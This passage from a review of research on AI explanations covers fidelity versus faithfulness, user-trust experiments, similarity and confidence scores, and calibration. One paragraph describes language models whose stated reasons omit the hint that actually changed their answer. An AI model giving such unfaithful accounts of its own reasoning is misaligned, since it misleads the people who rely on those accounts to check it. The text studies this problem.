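The usual compromise is to show a short statement and let users open the details. Larasati's interviewees liked this idea. Similarly, Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting users move from the reasons for one recommendation to an overview of the method. Kizilcec suggests an option to find out more about the system, and Bussone and colleagues would let clinicians ask what a certainty figure means and how the system arrived at it. None of these studies compared people who could open details with people who saw everything at once.

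The language-model experiments indirectly support showing a short explanation by default. If lay users can't judge the reasons, a long default explanation makes them more confident without making them more discerning, and a short one avoids this. But the clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study drew the wrong conclusion from a short list, and the details would have corrected them only if they had opened the full explanation.

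People may not open explanations often. Kulesza's participants rarely used the overview, even though it was on paper in front of them and seemed to help those who did. Kulesza and colleagues cite a theory that people do this kind of work only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. They also cite research by Bunt and colleagues, in which people who couldn't control a system's reasoning had very little interest in having it explained. Many loan officers can't change the scorecard, but they have a reason to look at an explanation when they must defend a refusal.

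Spillner and colleagues' results suggest that people would mostly open the details when they disagree with the advice. This is a sensible use of time, but it means they would rarely see the details when they make the same mistake as the system. Suppose a system gives wrong advice on 20 applications, and the officer initially agrees with it on 12. If the officer opens the details in 60% of disagreements and 10% of agreements (invented rates), they will read them for about 6 of the 20 errors, and in about 5 of those 6 they already disagreed with the advice.

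Xuan and colleagues' results point to a further problem. People who don't notice that something is missing have no reason to look for it. The researchers propose stating an explanation's limits openly, which would be easy in the short version. Dana's could read, "This application lost the most points for debts, but five other factors counted too. It fell three points short of a second look." This is hardly longer than the general explanation, and it gives the officer a reason to open the full table.

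## Experiments on whether users notice untruthful explanations

Saying what an explanation leaves out helps only if the explanation is true. AI advice with an explanation can go wrong in three ways. A system might read a chest X-ray, suggest pneumonia and explain that there is a white patch at the base of the left lung.

- The answer may be wrong, because the patient has a partly collapsed lung and not pneumonia.
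- The explanation may be false about the world, because the patch is in the right lung.
- The explanation may misdescribe how the system reached its answer. The patch is exactly where the explanation puts it, but the system reacted to a label in the corner of the image, which shows that the image came from a ward full of pneumonia patients.

Each of these can happen without the others. A system that relies on the label may still be right about the pneumonia and describe the patch accurately. The doctor can look for the patch, and later tests may settle the diagnosis, but neither will show that the system relied on the label. An explanation is faithful only if it describes what the system did. Many experiments on "incorrect" explanations instead use false statements about the world, which users have a better chance of catching.

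### What fidelity measures

Computer scientists often measure how faithful an explanation is by its fidelity. When the explanation is a simpler model, fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the real one. For example, if a lender's neural network decides 100 loan applications and the lender explains it with the single rule "refuse anyone whose debt repayments exceed 35% of income", the rule's fidelity is the percentage of those applications on which it matches the network's decision.

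| | Network approves | Network refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule approves | 62 | 6 |
| Rule refuses | 4 | 28 |

The rule and the network agree on 62 + 28 = 90 applications, so the rule's fidelity is 90%. Even a rule that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 66%. Fidelity is lower for the 34 people whom the network refused, who are the most likely to want an explanation. The rule gives the opposite result for 6 of them (18%).

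Even a high fidelity score doesn't show that the rule gives the network's real reason. The network might ignore debts and base its decisions only on savings. If people with heavy debts usually have few savings, a rule about debts will agree with the network most of the time, but an applicant who uses savings to pay off debts will lower their chances of approval. A rule that perfectly copies a useless network also scores 100%, so fidelity doesn't show whether the network is right about who will repay or whether its stated confidence is justified.

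Explanations often come from a separate program added to a finished model. Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, points out that such explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful to the model, however plausible they seem. They have to simplify the model to suit human attention, and a designer could also deliberately make them persuasive but untruthful.

### Random words in offensive tweets

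Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether people notice low-fidelity explanations. Their 286 participants played the administrator of a social media channel for teenagers and decided which tweets were offensive. They judged 15 tweets alone, then again with labels from a classifier that was right on 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. The worst classifier was the same model as the best, but trained on reversed labels.

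Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw four highlighted words, which were either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random. The researchers checked fidelity by giving the classifier only the four words. The best classifier then produced the same label as for the whole tweet 98% of the time with the words that mattered most and 74% of the time with the random ones. Chance agreement would be 50%, because the two labels were equally common.

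Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust far more than the explanation did, and highlighting words never increased trust. With the best classifier, people trusted the system less when they saw highlighted words, whether these were faithful or random. They also felt they understood the system almost as well with random words as with faithful ones (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9), although the random words revealed almost nothing about how it worked.

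People trusted the system less with random words than with faithful ones only when the classifier was 76% accurate. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that this classifier's three or four mistakes per set made people more alert. This would fit a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people for a favour at a copying machine. People complied about as often for a nonsense reason as for a real one, unless complying had more serious consequences.

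Fidelity did seem to affect behaviour with the best classifier, but for the worse. When the classifier was wrong, participants switched from the right answer to its label in 36% of possible cases with faithful words, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. Seeing the classifier's real reasons may have made its mistakes more convincing. This evidence is weak because the classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to be misled, and each group had only about 30 people.

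Besides having low fidelity, the random words often looked silly. Someone who sees "the" and "at" highlighted as signs of offensive language can find this odd without knowing anything about the classifier. The experiment therefore can't show whether people noticed that an explanation was unfaithful or only that it was implausible. Papenmeier and colleagues say researchers should also test explanations that look meaningful but don't match the model.

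### Ears, whiskers and grass

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied whether explanations made sense to people. Sixty students looked at 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier that was right 95% or 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights over features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and a third saw highlights over the background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the highlights by hand, and there was no real classifier for them to be faithful or unfaithful to.

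Participants then predicted whether the system would label 50 new pictures correctly. Those who had seen the meaningless highlights expected fewer correct labels than the other two groups, even though the system had been right equally often for everyone. Participants could see how often it was right, because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart. Those who had seen meaningful highlights didn't expect more correct labels than those who had seen no explanation.

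The lower expectations may have been sensible, although Nourani and colleagues treat them as a misjudgement of the system's accuracy. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them will probably fail on a dog on a sofa, so its accuracy on past pictures overstates how well it will do on different ones.

Nourani and colleagues note that a real classifier might well rely on grass. A highlight over the grass would then be faithful, and one over the dog's ears would be false. If people responded as they did in this experiment, they would trust the system less with the faithful explanation than with the false one. Papenmeier and colleagues mention research by Feng and others in which faithful explanations did in fact make no sense to people.

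### Errors that show on the screen

People sometimes notice that an explanation is false. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice was right for six birds and wrong for the other six, and half of the explanations in each set were correct. For one group the explanation was a description of the bird, and for the other it was the three pictures that the system treated as most similar.

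The researchers called an explanation "correct" if it matched the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one. For example, one incorrect description said that a cerulean warbler has a grey head. Incorrect sets of pictures included at least two birds of a different species from the one named. The researchers did not test whether either kind of explanation was faithful.

When the AI was wrong, the 83 experts, who had done well on a preliminary test, correctly stuck with their own judgement 57% of the time if the pictures were incorrect, but only 29% if they were correct. Correct pictures made the wrong species look well supported, while incorrect ones were a visible warning because they didn't match the species the AI named. In one case, all three pictures showed the right species, the Tennessee warbler, beside advice that named another.

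Errors in the text did not help experts in this way. They also had little effect on non-experts, who accepted right advice almost as often with a false description as with a correct one. The difference was 3 percentage points, compared with 26 for pictures. Non-experts who read descriptions correctly identified 6% of the birds alone and 46% with the AI. Since the AI was right on 50%, they probably adopted its answer most of the time without being able to check the description.

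False explanations can also harm users after the advice has ended, as Buçinca and colleagues warned. *Don't Be Fooled*, a study of 160 people, found a "misinformation effect" when explanations were incorrect. Its participants classified architectural styles, and incorrect explanations made them worse at doing this on their own afterwards, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

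Errors in an explanation are easiest to catch when users need no expertise to see them. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted its route to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Anyone can see that such a route is impossible, although finding the place where it crosses the wall may take some effort in a long maze. Few explanations of a diagnosis or a loan decision are this easy to check.

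### Accurate observations, wrong diagnosis

An explanation can be accurate about the case and still support the wrong answer. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with advice from an AI that was right on 70% of them. The advice came with a written explanation, a heat map showing which parts of the image most influenced the AI, both, or neither. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but all the advice came from the same classifier.

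Three radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. The researchers explicitly distinguished this from how faithful the explanation was to the model and how convincing it was to people. They named the four possible combinations as follows:

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation is more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

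Explanations generally helped when their quality matched that of the advice. When the advice was wrong, a poor explanation alerted people to the error, while a good one made them more likely to accept the advice. In the "misleading" cases, people were 10% more likely to agree with wrong advice when they had written explanations than when they had no explanation.

Text explanations were especially persuasive. When the AI was wrong, people who read text alone were less accurate than those who saw only the heat map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3 points). When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people were more accurate with text alone than with the other formats, because they tended to agree with the AI anyway. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats.

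Participants preferred the written explanations and thought the system that used heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one that used text. They spent longer on each image with text (43 seconds, compared with 36 without an explanation), so haste doesn't explain why they overlooked errors. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, they did best with text and a heat map together, 7.1 points better than with text alone, perhaps because they could check whether both pointed to the same part of the lung.

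Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found a similar problem in hiring. They asked 218 people to judge how suitable six job applicants were, using each applicant's CV and a score from an AI. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

Participants gave their own score for each applicant, so the researchers could measure how far they moved from the AI's score, not just whether they accepted or rejected it. Participants noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores and trusted them less, but those who saw explanations stayed closer to these scores than those who didn't. Explanations had little effect when the scores were accurate. The explanations apparently gave people a reason to accept a mismatch between the CV and the score, whereas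 Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to draw attention to it.

### Language models that explain themselves

In the X-ray experiment, a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports first chose a finding and then wrote an explanation for it. The explanation therefore resembled what a radiologist would write about a patient with that finding, regardless of what in the image had led the model to choose it. The radiologists who rated the explanations could judge whether they described the X-ray correctly, but not whether they gave the model's actual reasons for choosing the finding.

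The same problem arises when a chatbot gives an answer and then its reasons. The reasons are more text from the same model and may not describe the computation behind the answer. Kayser and colleagues cite several studies that have tried to measure how faithful such text is. A simple test is to add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a hint that a professor favours C makes a model switch to C on 30 questions, but only 12 of its explanations mention the professor. The model has then disclosed the real cause in 40% of cases. The other 18 explanations might still contain good arguments for C.

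In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants read explanations that always supported a language model's answer, even when it was wrong. Those who trusted the AI more or found the explanations more helpful performed worse. These are only correlations, and people who knew less about the questions may have trusted the AI more. But the results suggest that neither trust nor perceived helpfulness is a good sign that someone has checked an explanation.

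### Why truthfulness may leave no mark on trust

Baer and colleagues come closest to testing faithfulness without changing how plausible an explanation looks. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy lines into two classes. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A highlight was supposed to mark this peak or valley, but its overlap with the correct location was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which of four groups the participant was in. The highlights otherwise looked the same. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

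Participants in the four groups, ordered from the most faithful highlights to the least, predicted correctly 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but the last two groups did clearly worse than the group with fully faithful highlights. Nobody in the last two groups got more than 75% right.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less. With fully faithful highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 40% and 37% still agreed with the two least faithful versions, even though most of them could barely predict the AI better than chance. They had also learned in the practice round when their predictions were wrong. People who use AI advice outside experiments often get no such feedback, so unfaithful explanations may affect their ratings even less.

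Faithful highlights did not always lead to understanding either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers correctly, and only 12 of them could describe the rule. The highlights showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

The results make sense given that people in most of these experiments had no way to compare an explanation with the system's behavior. A doctor can judge whether an explanation is plausible by comparing it with the X-ray and with medical knowledge. To find out whether it is faithful, the doctor has to test the system, for example by covering the label in the corner of the image and running the case again. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) adds that explanations can make people more confident, and make AI seem more useful to them, without improving their decisions.

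People who see a faithful and an unfaithful explanation for the first time have no reason to trust the faithful one more if both are equally plausible. We could therefore learn little about the value of truthfulness from the unremarkable ratings for the "truthful" text in the 2020 experiment, even if the mammography tool had been real.

Choosing explanations by their trust ratings could hide a fault. If the pneumonia system relies on the label in the corner, a faithful explanation would point to the label, and doctors would rightly trust the system less. An unfaithful explanation that pointed to the lung would probably get better ratings, and a company that chose it for its ratings would remove the doctors' best chance of discovering the problem.

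## Confidence and similarity figures: what they mean and how people read them

Even a true explanation can mislead people if they misread what a number in it measures. The texts in the 2020 breast-cancer experiment included the figures "19 in 20 similar images" and "95% similarities". The first counts images in a database, and the second is the system's measure of how alike images are. A worried reader could easily take either as a 95% chance of cancer, but working out a patient's chance of cancer requires further information, such as how common cancer is among the tool's users.

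### What a similarity score measures

An image-recognition system typically converts each image into a vector, a list of numbers recording the features it has learned to pick out. A common way to compare two vectors, a and b, is to take the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

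A score of 0.95 therefore means an angle of about 18 degrees. It doesn't mean that two images share 95% of their features, or necessarily that they are unusually alike. Suppose one mammogram has the vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so that their similarity is 0. If both vectors gain a third entry, with the value 4, for something all mammograms have in common, such as the outline of a breast, they become (1, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 4), and their similarity rises to 16/17, or about 0.94. The two images still differ in the same ways, and the increase comes entirely from a feature that all mammograms share.

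A high similarity to malignant images means little unless we also know the similarity to benign ones. Suppose a patient's mammogram scores 0.95 on average against malignant images and 0.94 against benign ones. Both figures are accurate, but the first alone suggests cancer and the second alone suggests a benign result. Readers need the score for the alternative, or foil, to see that the case is nearly a tie.

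Even together, the two figures don't give the probability of cancer. A gap of 0.01 between them could be important in one system and trivial in another. To find out what the gap means in their system, the developers would have to check how many past patients with similar scores turned out to have cancer.

### From 19 similar images to a 16% chance of cancer

Suppose the tool finds the 20 images in its database most similar to the patient's, and 19 are malignant. This count depends partly on how many malignant images the developers put into the database, where they may be far more common than among the cases the tool would meet in use. "19 in 20 similar images" still looks more trustworthy than a confidence figure because it counts actual cases.

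Let half of the database be malignant, while only 1% of the tool's users have cancer. We can correct for the difference with Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. In the whole database, the odds of malignancy are 1 to 1. Among the 20 nearest images they are 19 to 1, so looking like this patient's image multiplies the odds by 19. A user's odds of cancer before the scan are 1 to 99. After it, they are:

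19 × 1/99 = 19/99

Odds of 19 to 99 are a chance of 19/(19 + 99), or about 16%.

The same calculation may be easier to follow with counts of people. Of 10,000 users, 100 have cancer and 9,900 don't. Suppose 19% of those with cancer have a scan like this one, compared with 1% of those without. Then 19 people with cancer and 99 without it have such a scan, so 19 of these 118 people have cancer.

The answer changes greatly with the share of users who have cancer:

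| Users who have cancer | Chance of cancer with 19 malignant neighbours out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

Reading "19 in 20" as a 95% chance is correct only if cancer is as common among users as in the database. For patients whose doctors sent them for a scan because of a lump, 1% would probably be too low.

The calculation also assumes that the database's malignant images are typical of patients with cancer, and its benign images typical of patients without it. If the benign images came mostly from young women, or from a different make of scanner, the factor of 19 could be badly wrong. The database's labels must also be right, and the 20 images must be similar enough to the patient's to be relevant.

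Twenty images are also a small sample. If 15 of them were malignant, the odds would rise only threefold and the chance of cancer would be 3%. If all 20 were malignant, the formula would make cancer certain, which 20 images cannot justify. Several of the images may also come from the same patient, and these would provide less evidence than images from different patients.

A high accuracy rate can mislead in the same way. If a tool correctly labels 95% of malignant images and 95% of benign ones, a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.95/0.05, which is again 19. When 1% of users have cancer, only about 16% of those with a positive result have it.

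### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score, unlike a similarity score, is supposed to be a probability. When a system chooses between labels, the score is usually the probability that it assigns to the label it picks. But the system can assign probabilities that are too high or too low. It is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the share of right answers equals the confidence:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

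Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 80 of them are right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

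Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number. If the system gave only those 100 answers, its ECE is 0.15. If it also gave 300 answers with 70% confidence and got 210 right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE falls to 100/400 × 0.15, or about 0.04. The ECE is now low, even though there is still a large error in the answers that people are most likely to accept.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful scores either. A system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, but users can't tell from its scores which answers to check. A system can also lose its calibration when it is used on a new population. A tool that was perfectly calibrated on the half-malignant database would report 95% for the patient whose real chance of cancer is 16%.

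Users may see several such numbers at once. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed people two scores from 0 to 100. The melanoma score showed how likely a patch of skin was to be cancerous, and the reliability score showed how well the image fitted the system's training data. One image scored 98 for melanoma but 11 for reliability. The 11 means that the training data included few images of this kind, so the 98 is less conclusive than it looks. The classifier's result on a standard test, 0.95, measured how often it would give a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole.

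### Helping people decide when to rely

Showing a confidence score can help because the score can differ from one answer to the next. A loan officer who knows only that a system is right on 80% of applications can't tell which ones need a second look. With a calibrated score, the officer could follow the system when the score is high and think harder when it is low.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with 72 people, who predicted whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and how many people out of 10 with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions, each time choosing whether to keep their own or use the model's. Half also saw how many times out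 of 10 the model was right about similar individuals. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

People who saw the figures relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%. Below that, the figures made little difference. People who didn't see them relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. The figures had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its prediction.

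Supporters of confidence scores would hope for this result, but it didn't make people's final predictions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level, because the individuals that were hard for it to classify were also hard for people.

A calibrated confidence score is most useful to people who are more accurate than the model on the cases where its confidence is low. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 high-confidence cases and 55 of 100 low-confidence ones. Someone who always follows it gets 150 of the 200 right. Someone who uses their own judgement on the low-confidence cases gets 147 right if they are correct on 52% of them, and 165 if they have information the model lacks and are correct on 70%.

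Zhang and colleagues also gave nine people a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, with no confidence figure. The researchers had expected an uncertain prediction to look uncertain on the chart, but the chart didn't help people adjust their reliance. The comparison groups were just as small, which was enough to show the effect of confidence but not to rule out a smaller benefit from the chart.

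### Confidence beside a track record

People usually know more about a system than its confidence, and other information can matter more to them. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) asked 1,224 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person saw a model's predictions with confidence scores that were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. At the start, each person was told that the model had been 60% or 90% accurate in earlier tests. After 20 predictions, they learned that the model had been right on 55% or 95% of them, and then they made 20 more.

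The table shows how much a higher value of each figure changed people's responses in the second half, in standard deviations:

| | Belief that the predictions were right | Switching to the model's prediction | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but didn't make them follow the predictions more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. The effect on belief may be partly an artefact. People rated the chance that a prediction was right on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score they had just seen, so they may have just adjusted that number a little.

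Relying on observed accuracy was not obviously wiser. In the second half, everyone saw the same 20 predictions, 16 of them correct, whether the model had previously been right 55% or 95% of the time. Twenty predictions are too few to establish a system's accuracy, and a user who has seen 19 correct predictions may ignore a low confidence score on the twentieth.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, but the two experiments varied confidence differently. In the income task, the confidence each person saw varied from case to case. In the dating task, it stayed within a fairly narrow range, so people had less reason to treat one prediction differently from another. People may use confidence to choose which answers to accept and a system's record to decide how much to trust it overall. Individuals probably differ as well. Rechkemmer and Yin cite research by Suresh and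 colleagues in which people's ability to adjust to confidence scores seemed to depend on their skill in maths and logic.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight loan applications to approve or refuse. As in earlier work, people agreed with the AI more when its confidence was high. They also found the task less mentally demanding. The confidence score may not fully explain this, because a system tends to be most confident about clear-cut applications, on which people would often agree with it anyway.

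The participants considered the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy the least important information on the screen, after the loan details and the explanation. If the confidence score did influence them, they may not have realised how much. A designer who asked users which parts of the screen they needed might remove the score without learning that it affected their decisions. Clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, largely ignored the percentages beside the diagnoses.

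### Numbers without a meaning

People can also find numbers impressive without knowing what they measure. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) asked 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no background in AI to imagine being stranded on another planet. The participants watched three robots try to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in plain language, one only announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

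Participants didn't know that the numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robot chose the move with the highest value, but the values didn't show why that move was better.

The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet they ranked it as more intelligent. Some took the numbers as evidence that it was following an algorithm, although all three robots used the same one. Others thought the numbers would be useful for fixing faults. Some people without an AI background couldn't understand the numbers and took that as a sign of higher intelligence.

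Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers, but the faith was limited. Both groups generally ranked the robot that gave reasons above the one that gave numbers. People without an AI background also preferred the robot that only announced its moves to the one that gave numbers, on every measure except intelligence. Participants' comments show how some of them reasoned, but the experiment didn't test whether the numbers would lead anyone to follow bad advice.

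*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, warns that a designer could deliberately show manipulated numbers to win people's trust. A designer could also mislead readers with accurate numbers, for instance by reporting the 0.95 similarity to malignant images in the mammogram example and omitting the 0.94 similarity to benign ones.

### Face labels and similar cases

A system's answer can also influence people's own judgements of similarity. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Before some ratings, the volunteers saw a label giving an earlier decision about whether the two faces belonged to the same person.

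The labels didn't make volunteers better or worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. But they changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match, shifting ratings by a full step on the scale. Privacy SOS, a campaigning website, describes that step as the difference between "I am not sure" and being somewhat certain that the faces belong to the same person.

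Suppose volunteers without labels accept 70 of 100 true matches and 30 of 100 false ones. If the label "same person" makes them readier to accept any pair, those figures might rise to 82 and 45. According to the usual statistical model of such judgements, they would tell pairs apart about as well as before, but they would accept 50% more false matches. These figures are invented, but Howard and colleagues found the same pattern. Earlier researchers had assumed instead that labels distracted people from the faces, in which case encouraging them to look harder might have solved the problem.

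People are also unreliable at correcting a face-matching system's errors. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, people working with a simulated system were never as accurate as the system alone. Even when the system made mistakes only on the pairs that people found easiest, they often failed to correct them and overruled many of its correct decisions. Police officers who review possible matches face a similar task.

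A system could avoid some misunderstandings by showing users the similar cases along with a count or score. A patient could then look at the 20 nearest mammograms. But similar cases can persuade people whether or not the system is right. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 659 people who identified handwritten digits and 665 who judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw similar examples, the features that mattered to the prediction, or a rule. Examples were the most persuasive explanation in both tasks, even when the AI was wrong.

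High confidence may make this worse. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed confident but wrong AI advice more often when the AI showed examples than when it showed features or rules. They also describe an income-prediction study by Chen and colleagues that was more favourable to examples. People shown examples did better than people without AI help when the AI was right, and feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance when it was wrong.

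Examples can mislead users because the system chooses them by the same measure of similarity that led to its answer. If it misclassifies a harmless lump as a tumour because of a shadow, the most similar examples it finds may well be tumours with similar shadows. To a lay user, a row of 19 malignant images would look like strong evidence. The row also omits the base rate, because it doesn't show how many healthy people have scans like the user's.

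In Spitzer and colleagues' study, experts were better at resisting wrong advice when the pictures visibly didn't match the bird the AI had named. This suggests that examples help people who know what to look for. Showing the nearest benign images beside the nearest malignant ones, much as Larasati's interviewees wanted, might also help, because it would reveal near-ties such as 0.95 and 0.94.

### Changing the wording

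One way to prevent misreadings is to give natural frequencies, which express a probability as a count of people. Zhang and colleagues used "times out of 10" because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They didn't compare this wording with a percentage, so their experiment can't show whether it helped.

A count must also refer to the right group. "19 in 20 similar images" is a frequency, but it counts images in a database rather than users. A better version would be "Of every 100 users with a scan like yours, about 16 have cancer and 84 do not." This accounts for how common cancer is and shows readers that most people with a scan like theirs do not have cancer.

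In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain how accurate an AI system was. The analogies made the accuracy figure easier to understand but didn't necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or their performance with it. Someone who understands that a system is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right in a particular case.

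Another option is to replace numbers with phrases such as "likely correct". Rechkemmer and Yin think this might have changed their results, but they didn't test it. Phrases avoid the false precision of "95%" and are hard to mistake for similarity scores. But one person may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, and researchers can't measure a phrase's calibration until someone gives it a numerical meaning. A designer could use both, as in "likely (about 7 in 10)".

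### Correcting the number

No wording can fix a figure that is wrong. Recalibration corrects the score itself by comparing past scores with what turned out to be true. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a raw score s into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

The developers choose A and B to fit cases whose outcomes they know. For the mammography tool, s could be the similarity to malignant images minus the similarity to benign ones, which is 0.01 for our patient. With A = 50 and B = −2.15, the formula would turn 0.01 into a 16% chance of cancer and a difference of 0.06 into a 70% chance. The cases need to resemble the patients the tool is used on, and the developers must refit A and B if those patients change.

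Some evidence suggests that better calibration helps people. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a system that sorted images. One version's confidence was high whether it was right or wrong, while the other's matched its accuracy more closely. People did better with the calibrated version. They seem to have been able to use the extra information, unlike the participants in the income task.

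However, well-calibrated confidence figures don't always lead to the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system appeared overconfident. This could happen whenever people are too reluctant to follow a system that is more accurate than they are.

Exaggerated confidence would do harm if the system were poor, just as a satisfying explanation would, because people would follow more of the bad advice. Users could no longer protect themselves by using the confidence scores to tell good answers from bad.

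### Telling people about the system's limits

Developers can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version of this, telling some participants that the model didn't use marital status, the most informative fact about a person's income. These participants followed the model about as often as others followed the full one. That was reasonable, because leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

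Ventura and colleagues tested a stronger warning with 418 people in the UK. Participants judged 15 predictions from the skin-cancer system, which also showed which parts of the image had influenced it. Before they began, one group received basic information without examples, and three others also saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. A fifth group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's scores, even though the patient's skin was the same.

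The researchers expected the warning to bring people's trust closer to the system's real performance. They consider this partly confirmed because people who received the warning differed from those who received only basic information. But the warning group trusted the individual predictions more, at about 73 out of 100 compared with 67, and estimated the system's accuracy to be about 6 percentage points higher. Whether these higher ratings were better calibrated depended on which of six performance measures the researchers compared them with.

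The warning may not have caused the difference, since the warning group had also seen examples and the basic group hadn't. A fairer comparison is with people who saw both kinds of example but no warning, and their ratings did not clearly differ from the warning group's. Perhaps the examples made the system seem more familiar, or admitting a weakness made its developers seem honest. People had apparently noticed the warning, because the group that received it scored higher on questions checking this.

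Participants' trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. Ventura and colleagues had expected experience to help, but participants never learned which predictions were right. They could see that the system's confidence was high or that an image was unlike its training images, but they couldn't learn whether a melanoma score of 98 usually meant melanoma.

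## Medical trials with lay people and clinicians, and reviews that pool studies

Few of the experiments so far tested lay people and professionals side by side. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave both groups the same four forms of AI advice about skin diseases. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The detailed figures come from the 2025 preprint.

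### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

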